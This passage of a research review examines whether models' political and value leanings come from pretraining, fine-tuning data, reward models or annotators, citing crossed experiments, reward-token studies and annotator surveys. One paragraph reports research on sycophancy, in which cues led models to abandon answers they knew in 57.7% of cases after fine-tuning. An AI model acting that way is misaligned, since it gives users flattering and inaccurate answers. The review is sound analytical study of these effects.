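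Liu and colleagues tested whether opinions spread the same way. Their teachers were pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models that leaned toward opposite groups. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a test of common-sense reasoning, general knowledge or grade-school arithmetic. The researchers fine-tuned smaller student models from three families on these answers, then gave the students the opinion questions. The preference gap is the agreement score of the student whose teacher leaned toward the first group, minus that of the student whose teacher leaned toward the second.

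| Model | Gap on covered questions | Gap on questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The gap was positive on average for every student model, training path, pair of groups and set of questions, but it was small, at most about 9% of the teachers' gap on covered questions. For comparison, the agreement scores of the party-trained models typically varied by 1 to 8 points across random seeds. Because the gap was consistent across groupings, something probably passed from teacher to student, but a single student's lean could easily be noise.

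The students may not always have learned opinions from their teachers. On the common-sense questions, which had numbered options, the teachers chose "1" anywhere from 13% to 95% of the time. A student could pick up this habit and appear to agree with whichever group's answers tend to come first. This can't fully explain the gap, because it also appeared with lettered options and with written arithmetic solutions.

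Subliminal learning seems to depend heavily on how the teacher and student models are related. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when both derive from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured this in very small base models, using number sequences and a preference for an animal. When the teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97% of the students ended up more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, only 14% of the students did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

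Tang and colleagues also found part of the mechanism by replacing the teacher's number sequences with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the teacher's. In the Pythia models, these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, so a student can pick up much of a preference just from how often the teacher uses each number. In the OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%.

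These experiments concerned animals, and political leanings could transfer less strongly between copies of one model. But if they follow the same pattern, a company that trains its next assistant on the answers of an earlier one built from the same base model risks passing on more of a lean than a company that uses a competitor's answers. A competitor's leanings still transfer more strongly through examples on the topic itself than through unrelated ones. WildChat's conversations changed Llama's probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 points, while Liu and colleagues' unrelated tasks produced a gap of less than 6 points between students, though the two measures are not strictly comparable.

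### Pretraining as the fixed starting point

Neither of the two main studies varies pretraining, and Bhatia and colleagues leave its influence to later work. Both studies use base models from more than one company, but these differ in size and design as well as training text, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the text.

Liu and colleagues also could not measure their base models' leanings. Before any post-training, the models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, a position bias much like the one Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues reasonably did not treat these answers as opinions. Their experiments therefore show how a mixture of answers changes a model, but not whether the change strengthened or opposed a leaning the model had already learned.

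They did find that the starting point matters more for some methods than for others. They repeated the party experiment with models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, which had measurable leanings. After SFT, these models' agreement scores differed by only 0.02 on average from those of the models that started from base versions. After DPO or GRPO, the scores differed more, especially when most of the training answers were Republican.

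## Experiments that cross base models with fine-tuning data

To compare the influence of the base model and the tuning data, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment. In the smallest version, they fine-tune two base models on each of two datasets and give the four resulting assistants the same test. Suppose each assistant writes 100 briefings on rent control, and the table shows how many briefings argue for it.

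| | Tuning dataset 1 | Tuning dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 80 | 75 |
| Base model B | 35 | 30 |

These invented results group by row. Changing the base model moves the count by 45 briefings and changing the dataset moves it by only 5, so pretraining matters much more. If the columns differed sharply and the rows barely did, the tuning data would matter much more. The results could also group neither way, for instance if dataset 1 pushed model A toward rent control and model B away from it. Model and dataset would then interact, meaning that the effect of a dataset would depend on the model.

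Even a clear grouping by row doesn't prove that the pretraining text is responsible, since the base models also differ in size and design.

### Swapping the tuning data of OLMo and T5

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used the design to study cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment that psychologists first described in people. Their base models were OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of multi-turn conversations, and Google had tuned T5 on Flan, which collects more than 1,000 language tasks in question-and-answer form. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model separately on each dataset, using LoRA and about 350,000 examples from Flan to match the size of Tulu-2. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which gave twelve models. The seed sets the order of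 the training examples and the starting values of the weights that LoRA adds.

They tested the models for 32 biases by comparing answers to paired prompts. In the test for anchoring, the model plays a quality manager who must decide what share of equipment to give to a new project. One version asks only for the share. The other first asks whether the manager intends to give more than 74%, and a model with an anchoring bias will then choose a higher share. The bias score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the model errs in the direction people usually do. For most biases, scores within about 0.09 of zero are indistinguishable from no bias. The table shows the scores for three of the biases, averaged over the seeds.

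| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The framing effect, in which a choice changes with the wording of the same facts, depends on the base model. Loss aversion, or weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, depends on the tuning data. Information bias, or seeking information that can't affect the decision, is clear in only one combination of base model and tuning data.

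Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and checked whether models with the same base model or the same tuning data lay closer together. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when the groups overlap completely. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. They also ran an algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without any labels, using scores for 6,000 individual scenarios. It divided the models by base model, with two exceptions.

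The researchers conclude that the biases "primarily originate from pretraining". The evidence supports the narrower claim that the base model had more influence than the tuning data. A silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups overlap heavily. On average, two models with different base models were only about 12% further apart than two with the same one, so most of the difference between any two models came from something else. They also chose OLMo and T5 because the developers' own tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests, which makes a gap between these base models more likely than for an arbitrary pair.

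The same pattern appeared in six models that other groups had built by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 and Mistral on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. This is some evidence that LoRA did not cause the result. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible grouping would arise by chance one time in ten.

### How much chance alone moves a score

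Changing only the seed could change a single bias score a lot. After tuning on Tulu-2, the three copies of OLMo scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. The three copies of T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favoring one's own group. Averaged over all the biases, the standard deviation across seeds was between 0.08 and 0.13 in the four combinations of model and data. After averaging over seeds, the scores were on average only about 0.1 from zero. Overall scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, varied by two points at most, although scores in its subject areas varied almost as much as the biases.

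Averaging over seeds recovered part of the pattern. The averaged scores correlated with those of the developers' own tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations are modest for models with the same base and the same kind of tuning data, though the use of LoRA and the smaller Flan set probably lowered them somewhat.

Studies that compare a published base model with its published assistant have only one copy of each, so they cannot tell a lasting effect of post-training from random variation between training runs. Political stances may be steadier than these biases, since changing the seed usually moved the agreement scores of Liu and colleagues' party-trained models by less than ten points.

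### "Love" and "Freedom" in reward models

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it may keep leanings that no annotator expressed.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten open reward models, four based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one based on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

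When the researchers considered only the base model, it accounted for 27% of the variance in how similarly the ten models ranked the tokens. When they also considered each model's developer, size and position on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the explained variance. The best-fitting regression kept the base model as a second factor, but with a much smaller coefficient (0.05, against 0.69 for leaderboard position). Ten models are too few to separate these factors cleanly. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion weights and were among the top five on the leaderboard, while no Llama model had more than 8 billion or ranked above tenth.

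Some features of the scores probably came from the preference data. Several models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think such words appear disproportionately in answers that annotators rejected as unsafe, so the models learned to mark down the words themselves.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, testing whether the difference between "Love" and "Freedom" was part of a wider pattern. They gave the same ten models 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists had sorted into agency, which covers individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, which covers relationships ("friends", "love").

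For the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words (about achievement) higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words (about relationships) higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The two families' average ranks differed by about 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

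The families also differed on words for moral values. Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, while Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists usually associate care and fairness with liberals and the other three with conservatives, so neither family's profile matches one political side. The differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse when the question asked for the worst thing, so the scores for these words may partly reflect how readily a model accepts them as answers to any question.

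Christian and colleagues looked for the same split in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability each model gave them as answers. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained ones, which had not yet been trained on annotators' rankings. This is the best evidence in the study that the split began in pretraining, although it cannot show whether text about freedom or some other difference between the two base models produced the split.

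### How much preference data weakens the inherited lean

If the lean comes from the base model, more preference data should reduce it. To measure this, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical settings. They used ranked pairs from two public collections, about 77,000 from Skywork and between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback. These runs cross base models with data sources and also vary the amount of data.

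On the Skywork pairs, the gap between the two families was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma model's scores for agency words such as "choice" rose, as did the Llama model's scores for communion words such as "families", but the gap never closed completely. The choice of collection made little difference, while the amount of data mattered more. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. For comparison, the 33,000 prompts that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model would yield 198,000 pairs if annotators ranked four answers to each, though pairs from the same prompt contain overlapping information.

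Two results suggest that 100,000 pairs will not always be enough to close the gap between reward models built on different base models. A reward model that Christian and colleagues built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favored communion even more than the Gemma one, and after 100,000 pairs it still differed clearly from the other two. Another group's Gemma and Llama reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That group's training method deliberately preserves the model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues fixed the random seed for their runs, so their results don't show how much the gap would vary between runs.

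### Why the starting model's lean survives reward tuning

Part of the reason a starting model's lean persists is mathematical. Reward tuning begins with a model that gives each possible answer *y* to a prompt a probability *p*₀(*y*). Training looks for new probabilities *p*(*y*) that earn a high average reward *r*(*y*) without moving too far from the old ones. Formally, it maximizes

Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − (1/β) Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)]

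The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved, and a larger β makes the penalty for moving weaker. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This means that the quantity

*r*(*y*) − (1/β) log [*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)]

must be the same for every answer. Solving for *p*(*y*) gives the tuned model:

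*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(β *r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The tuned probability is therefore proportional to the starting probability times exp(β × reward). To compare an answer A that favors rent control with an answer B that opposes it, divide one probability by the other, which cancels *Z*, and take logarithms:

log [*p*(A) / *p*(B)] = log [*p*₀(A) / *p*₀(B)] + β [*r*(A) − *r*(B)]

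On the log-odds scale, the tuned model's lean is the starting model's lean plus the scaled difference in reward. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the lean stays the same. This may be common, because Bhatia and colleagues rarely found a difference in stance between the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference datasets.

Under the formula, two models can also appear to converge while the gap between their log-odds stays the same. Suppose one model argues for rent control 70% of the time and another 40%, and the same reward adds 3 to the log-odds of both. They end up at about 98% and 93%, so the gap in percentages shrinks from 30 points to about 5.

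The results on reward models complicate the formula, which treats the reward as independent of the starting model. Developers often build the reward model on a model related to the assistant. The base model's lean then enters twice, through *p*₀ and through *r*, and a weaker penalty for moving away from *p*₀ would reduce only the first contribution.

Any two models that give every answer some probability can also be treated as if one were the other after reward tuning. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities serves as the implied reward. Christian and colleagues calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, giving more weight to answers that at least one of the models was likely to produce. For the smaller instruction-tuned versions, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in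 all 21 tested pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. To check the method, they trained a copy of Gemma to favor ten words, such as "hierarchy" and "duty", and the method recovered all ten.

The formula describes the ideal end of training, which real runs only approximate, but a crossed experiment with real preference training gave a result close to its prediction. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF preference data, using either DPO or PPO. The developers had already instruction-tuned both models, so the differences between them include the effects of that post-training. In the test, someone has baked a cake that deserves, for example, one star out of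 five, and the model chooses what the taster would say. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the model put on being informative and on being kind.

Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did, whichever dataset and method the researchers used. Tuning on HH-RLHF led to more weight on kindness than tuning on UltraFeedback, but neither dataset made the two models alike. One estimate, of how much the speaker wanted to appear informative rather than kind, did converge under PPO, ending at about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 in all four runs. All four used the same reward model, which was built on Llama 3.

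### Why policy stances seemed to follow the tuning data

Bhatia and colleagues also crossed base models with SFT datasets, and their results for policy stances group by dataset. On immigration, WildChat and Alpaca each shifted the Qwen models in the same direction as the Llama models.

One likely reason is that the tuning data covered the subject of the test in only one case. WildChat and Alpaca contain answers to political questions, whereas Tulu-2 and Flan probably contain little about anchoring or framing, and few annotators rank one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world. Liu and colleagues' models likewise had stronger leanings on questions that their training data covered.

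SFT and reward tuning also have different targets. SFT maximizes the probability of the example answers, so its target is a model that reproduces the proportions in the examples, regardless of *p*₀. The starting model matters only because training stops before reaching that target and because the examples provide little information about other subjects. Reward tuning's target depends on *p*₀ however long training runs. A developer who wants to move a stance away from the base model's should therefore have more success with examples on the topic than with rankings under a strong penalty.

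Bhatia and colleagues measured how far tuning moved a stance, while Itzhak and colleagues measured which tuned models resembled each other. Tuning can shift models a lot while those with the same base still resemble each other closely. On one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored close to zero, at 0.04 and −0.03. After the developers' tuning they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, OLMo's average score stayed negative (−0.20 on Tulu-2 and −0.23 on Flan) and T5's stayed positive (0.08 and 0.10). Tuning brought out the bias, but the base model determined its direction, so someone who only compared scores before and after tuning would attribute the bias to post-training and miss the base model's role.

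*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* compares the effect of cues on a model's answers across training stages. The share of cases in which a cue made a model abandon an answer it knew rose from 5.3% before supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to 57.7% after it, the largest change between any two stages. The biased behavior arose almost entirely in SFT, but the researchers found a weak trace of the corresponding direction in the model's internal representations before tuning, which tuning strengthened three- to fivefold.

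Differences in measurement and subject could therefore explain much of the disagreement, but nobody has tested this on one set of models. Itzhak and colleagues have published their twelve tuned models, so researchers could ask those models Bhatia and colleagues' questions on immigration and abortion and see whether their stances group by base model, as their biases tended to, or by tuning data.

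## Annotators and the instructions they are given

People who trace a model's leaning to its annotators may mean that the annotators ranked answers by their own views, or that they followed instructions that favored some answers over others. Suppose a landlord and a tenant work as annotators and compare two briefings on rent control, one opening with the slower growth in rents and the other with the weak quarterly results. Going by their own taste, they will probably disagree, and the assistant's leaning will depend on which of them the company hired. If the company has told them to prefer the more cautious briefing, both may well choose the second, and the leaning comes from whoever wrote that instruction.

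To separate the influence of annotators from that of their instructions, researchers could give each of several groups of annotators several sets of instructions and train a model on the data from each combination. Studies have compared groups of annotators, but there is little evidence on the effect of instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called for more study of how instructions affect the data in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT. Coyne (2026) made the same call in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

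### The people behind InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. The contractors wrote most of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked the answers that trained the reward model. Nineteen replied to a voluntary, anonymous survey, which did not ask about politics. Of those who replied, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a university degree.

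Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's tuned models of this period were closest to liberal, well-educated, high-income and less religious Americans. The survey shows that the annotators were well educated, but it doesn't establish the other traits. Its nineteen replies are too few to settle whether the models copied their annotators, but there is no obvious resemblance between them.

The researchers chose the contractors with four tests:

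- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political text. The researchers labeled the same text and measured how often the candidates agreed with them.
- Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
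- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers added this question because the law did not allow them to hire by demographic group.

They set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and a grade of 6 on the third, then used their judgment to make the final choice. Candidates who disagreed with them about what counts as an offensive political remark would have been more likely to miss the cutoff. The screening could therefore have narrowed the range of political views among the annotators, even though nobody asked candidates about their politics.

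The researchers also wrote the instructions, revised them during the project, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, and reversed this order for the final evaluation. The published excerpt from the evaluation instructions includes rules requiring kindness and forbidding the denigration of groups of people, but none for contested policy. Its political example concerns a factual error. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer points out that she didn't. In borderline cases, annotators were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

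When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, but they did not test this by changing the instruction. If that is right, the same instruction would lead annotators to favor a briefing on rent control that dwells on the weak quarterly results, whatever they thought of landlords.

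The researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so by proxy to OpenAI's. They also named as influences the annotators and the customers who supplied about 80% of the prompts for training the reward model. Many of these customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI added two more influences, informal conversations with the annotators and its own usage policies, and said that none of this guaranteed a match with the preferences of any broader group.

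Few of the rankings gave annotators much chance to express a political view. About 8% of the reward model's training prompts asked for opinionated content and about 1% for a moral judgment. The annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired through the same companies but did not screen, agreed 77.3% of the time. The researchers also split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. These models predicted the choices of the left-out group (69.6% accuracy) almost as well as those of the four groups they were trained on (72.4%).

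The choice among these annotators seems to have made little difference to the rankings on ordinary requests. The figures average over all the prompts, so they can't show whether it mattered on abortion or immigration. The annotators in the five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so they may have been more alike than members of the public are.

### Three roles for an annotator

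The role annotators are meant to play partly determines whose leanings a model reflects, but developers rarely specify that role. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities.

In the first, extension, annotators stand in for designers who do not have time to judge every answer. They should choose what the designers would choose, and the designers can overrule them. If this works, the model's leaning comes from the designers. An annotator's own politics is only a source of error, and a more diverse group of annotators has no value in itself.

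Annotators' second role is to give the designers evidence about something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a stated dose of medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. If annotators report on facts, the model's leaning should follow the facts, along with any mistakes the annotators share. If they report on a community's opinion, the model leans the way that community does.

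In the third role, authority, annotators have the right to decide because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. Designers have a reason to follow its decision even when they think it is wrong. The model's leaning then belongs to the public, if the annotators are a random or representative sample and the company has agreed to be bound by them.

The roles call for different procedures:

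| Role | Whom to hire | What disagreement means | Whose leaning results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | An error to correct | The designers' |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually an error to average out | Nobody's, if the annotators are right |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative group, or good judges of opinion | A real division to record | The community's |
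| Authority | A random or representative group | A dispute to settle by a fair rule | The public's |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because of the researchers' statement and the 75% cutoff. He classifies Anthropic's work from the same year as evidence because its researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not dismiss people for disagreeing. Neither company kept annotators consistently in one role. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, which makes sense only if they might know something the researchers didn't. Anthropic ran a chat channel about hard cases, where its staff's opinions could reach the annotators.

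Coyne recommends the authority role for annotators on politically controversial questions, such as whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election. He grants that who won is a matter of fact, but he thinks that refusing to say raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A company can't combine the authority role with extension, because hiring people for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that gives the group its authority. A company that presents its annotators as independent but selects them to agree with its staff would also mislead the public about who is responsible for the model's leanings, because it would seem to share responsibility while keeping control.

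Coyne's roles describe what annotators should do, so they can't by themselves show where a model's existing leaning came from. He points out that an annotator told only to pick "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment. Different annotators will probably choose differently, and the reward model then learns a mixture of their choices.

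### What different people prefer

Researchers have to remove the instructions to see annotators' own preferences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the source of Bhatia and colleagues' test questions. The 1,500 participants, crowdworkers born in 75 countries, talked with 21 language models about subjects they chose and rated the answers from 1 to 100, without any guidelines on what a good answer was. All the participants spoke English, and most were White, Western and well educated.

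Different groups preferred different models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants from the United States than overall. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, since scores from random samples of 100 people were noisy and barely separated the ten best models.

Groups also asked about different things. Participants from the United States raised abortion more often than those from any other region, so a model that handled abortion badly would rank lower there even if Americans judged its answers as others did. Ratings still differed when people asked nearly the same thing, as when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. These differences show that individuals disagree about the same subject, but not that their religion or country explains why.

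Kirk and colleagues also found that participants gave lower ratings to answers that refused to engage and, by a smaller margin, to answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." An assistant trained on these ratings would probably learn to take positions. So when an assistant declines to take a side on abortion, as Google's Gemma did with every user in Timoneda's test, an instruction or company rule is a more likely cause than the preferences of ordinary raters. This inference is tentative, because stylistic features such as length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

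Kirk and colleagues then simulated giving one group the power to choose a model for everyone. They drew samples from their British and American participants, picked the model each sample rated highest, and checked how well it suited other people. When only men chose, the result was generally worse for everyone else. When 100 White Americans chose, the whole population did better on average than when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-White participants did worse. Even the most popular model was American participants' first choice no more than 45% of the time.

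These results concern models that others had already trained, whereas *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) fine-tunes models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010), and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about as large. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's (p = 0.002).

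This is direct evidence that the choice of annotators can change a model's behavior. But emotional awareness and toxicity are not political stances, so the experiment can't show whether liberal annotators would make an assistant argue for rent control. The effects also seemed limited to the quality that participants rated. For example, training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness made no statistically significant difference to toxicity, though that doesn't prove there was no effect. The researchers' choice of what to have people rate therefore seems to have limited how the annotators could change the model.

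Other research is also mixed on how much annotators' backgrounds matter. Studies cited in *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that annotators' attributes affect how they label hate speech, sentiment and ideology. But a 2023 study it also cites found that a model given each annotator's identity and past labeling habits predicted labels no better than one given only the text.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

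Annotators need fairly stable views about the answers they rank if they are to pass their politics on to a model. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings one person gave to two nearly identical items in PRISM or in PluriHarms, a set of ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a rewording of it at 0.

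The researchers classified 44 of the PRISM contradictions, in which the prompt and answer were identical both times. They judged that in 25 the person had no real preference, as with the greeting. They attributed 14 to preferences formed on the spot from whatever stood out at the time, including most of the contradictions about values. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. The answer could seem balanced one day and evasive another. An assistant's habit of giving neutral answers may therefore depend on whether the instructions make annotators think of balance or evasiveness, though Ghafouri and colleagues did not vary instructions.

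They also tested whether demographic, ideological, psychological or behavioral traits predicted how inconsistent a person was. These traits explained little or none of the variation, although small effects remain possible. The test did not measure whether conservatives and liberals prefer different answers, so the result does not contradict the group differences in PRISM. But it means a company can't get steadier rankings simply by hiring from a particular group.

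Removing inconsistent annotators can still change what a model learns. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A company that removed inconsistent annotators only to improve data quality would end up with a stricter model.

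Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the rating scale. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict himself, so strict raters will tend to look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether dropping or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

### A left lean without political rankings

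If annotators' politics were the main source of the left lean, training that involved no judgments about politics should not produce one. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this with reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length.

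They first gave the statements to three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Annotators may have passed on their politics, but several other explanations also fit this result.

They then trained their own reward models on true and false statements. They used three sizes of Pythia base model and four datasets:

- claims about people, places and other subjects, based on Wikipedia;
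- science questions;
- questions designed to draw false answers out of language models;
- 4,000 plain facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

Each reward model learned to score the true statement or answer above the false one. Political content made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the researchers removed what they found. The models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left.

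No annotator had ranked political answers for the models Fulay and colleagues studied, so the models' lean can't have come from annotators' politics in the way people usually assume. It could instead have come from the base model, Pythia, whose training corpus, the Pile, also leaned left by Ceron and colleagues' count. Training a model to recognize true statements might also teach it to favor the style of encyclopedias and science writing, which it may have seen more often alongside left-leaning positions. Fulay and colleagues did not find the source of the lean.

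One reason for caution is that GPT-3.5 wrote the test statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive. Another is that the truth datasets may contain wording that is more common in left-leaning statements. To check for this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. On the dataset of plain facts, it showed a lean similar to that of the larger models, so wording is a likely explanation there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the larger models, but a model this simple can't rule out subtler patterns.

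On some subjects, the left-leaning statement may also be closer to the evidence. A model that had learned to prefer true statements about climate change would then tend to score it higher. This can't explain the result for labor unions, where the gap between left and right was the widest of the 15 topics reported for these models, since most disputes about unions are about values. The models also didn't lean left on every topic. When the average lean is combined with the separate effect of each topic, the models trained on facts favored the conservative statement clearly on the death penalty and slightly on taxation, education, higher education and health care. The ordinary reward models favored the conservative statement only on taxation.

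The experiment shows that a reward model can lean left without any influence from annotators' politics, but that influence might still add to the lean in models trained on ordinary preference data. Measuring how much would require training the same base model on both kinds of data, and the three public reward models had different base models from the Pythia ones. The researchers studied only reward models, so they did not test how far the lean would carry over into an assistant's answers.

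### AI graders and written principles

Some developers now use a language model instead of people to rank the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Coyne cites early studies in which it matched or outperformed human feedback on benchmarks, and it costs much less. The best-known form is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022. People at the company write a list of principles, and a model judges which of two answers follows them better.

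Replacing annotators with a model that grades answers against written principles changes who influences the leaning. In Coyne's terms, the designers take on a larger role because the principles are usually more specific than "avoid harm" and so contain more of the designers' own preferences. The grader still has to interpret the principles. If one asks for the more even-handed answer, the grader must decide whether it is more even-handed to open a briefing on rent control with the slower growth in rents or with the weak quarterly results, and its sense of "even-handed" comes from its training. Coyne describes the grader's judgment as evidence drawn from the huge body of text it learned from, which may reflect common moral opinion, independent moral reasoning or both.

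The grader's own leanings therefore matter much as a human annotator's would, but they apply to every comparison, whereas one unusual opinion among 40 annotators affects only a fraction of the rankings. A single model may repeat the same mistake throughout, such as judging statements by the party behind them, as Vallejo Vera and Driggers' models did.

Some versions of the method give the company less control over the principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, a group of outsiders chosen to be representative writes them, and the model extends that group's judgments instead of the designers'. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model works backward from human rankings to the principles that would explain them. This could help identify what annotators were actually rewarding, if the developers published the rankings.

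AI graders also make the missing experiment on instructions much easier. Researchers could keep the same grader and change one principle, or keep the principles and change the grader, then train an assistant on each set of rankings and compare the assistants' stances. Human annotators would have to rank the responses again for each new set of instructions, and they may remember the earlier round.

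### What developers don't disclose

An outsider would need to know three things to attribute a model's leaning to its annotators: their politics, the instructions they had at the time, and how many of the rankings came from contractors, from users and from other models. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the politics of InstructGPT's annotators, and the excerpts it published from their instructions were for the final evaluations, not for collecting training data.

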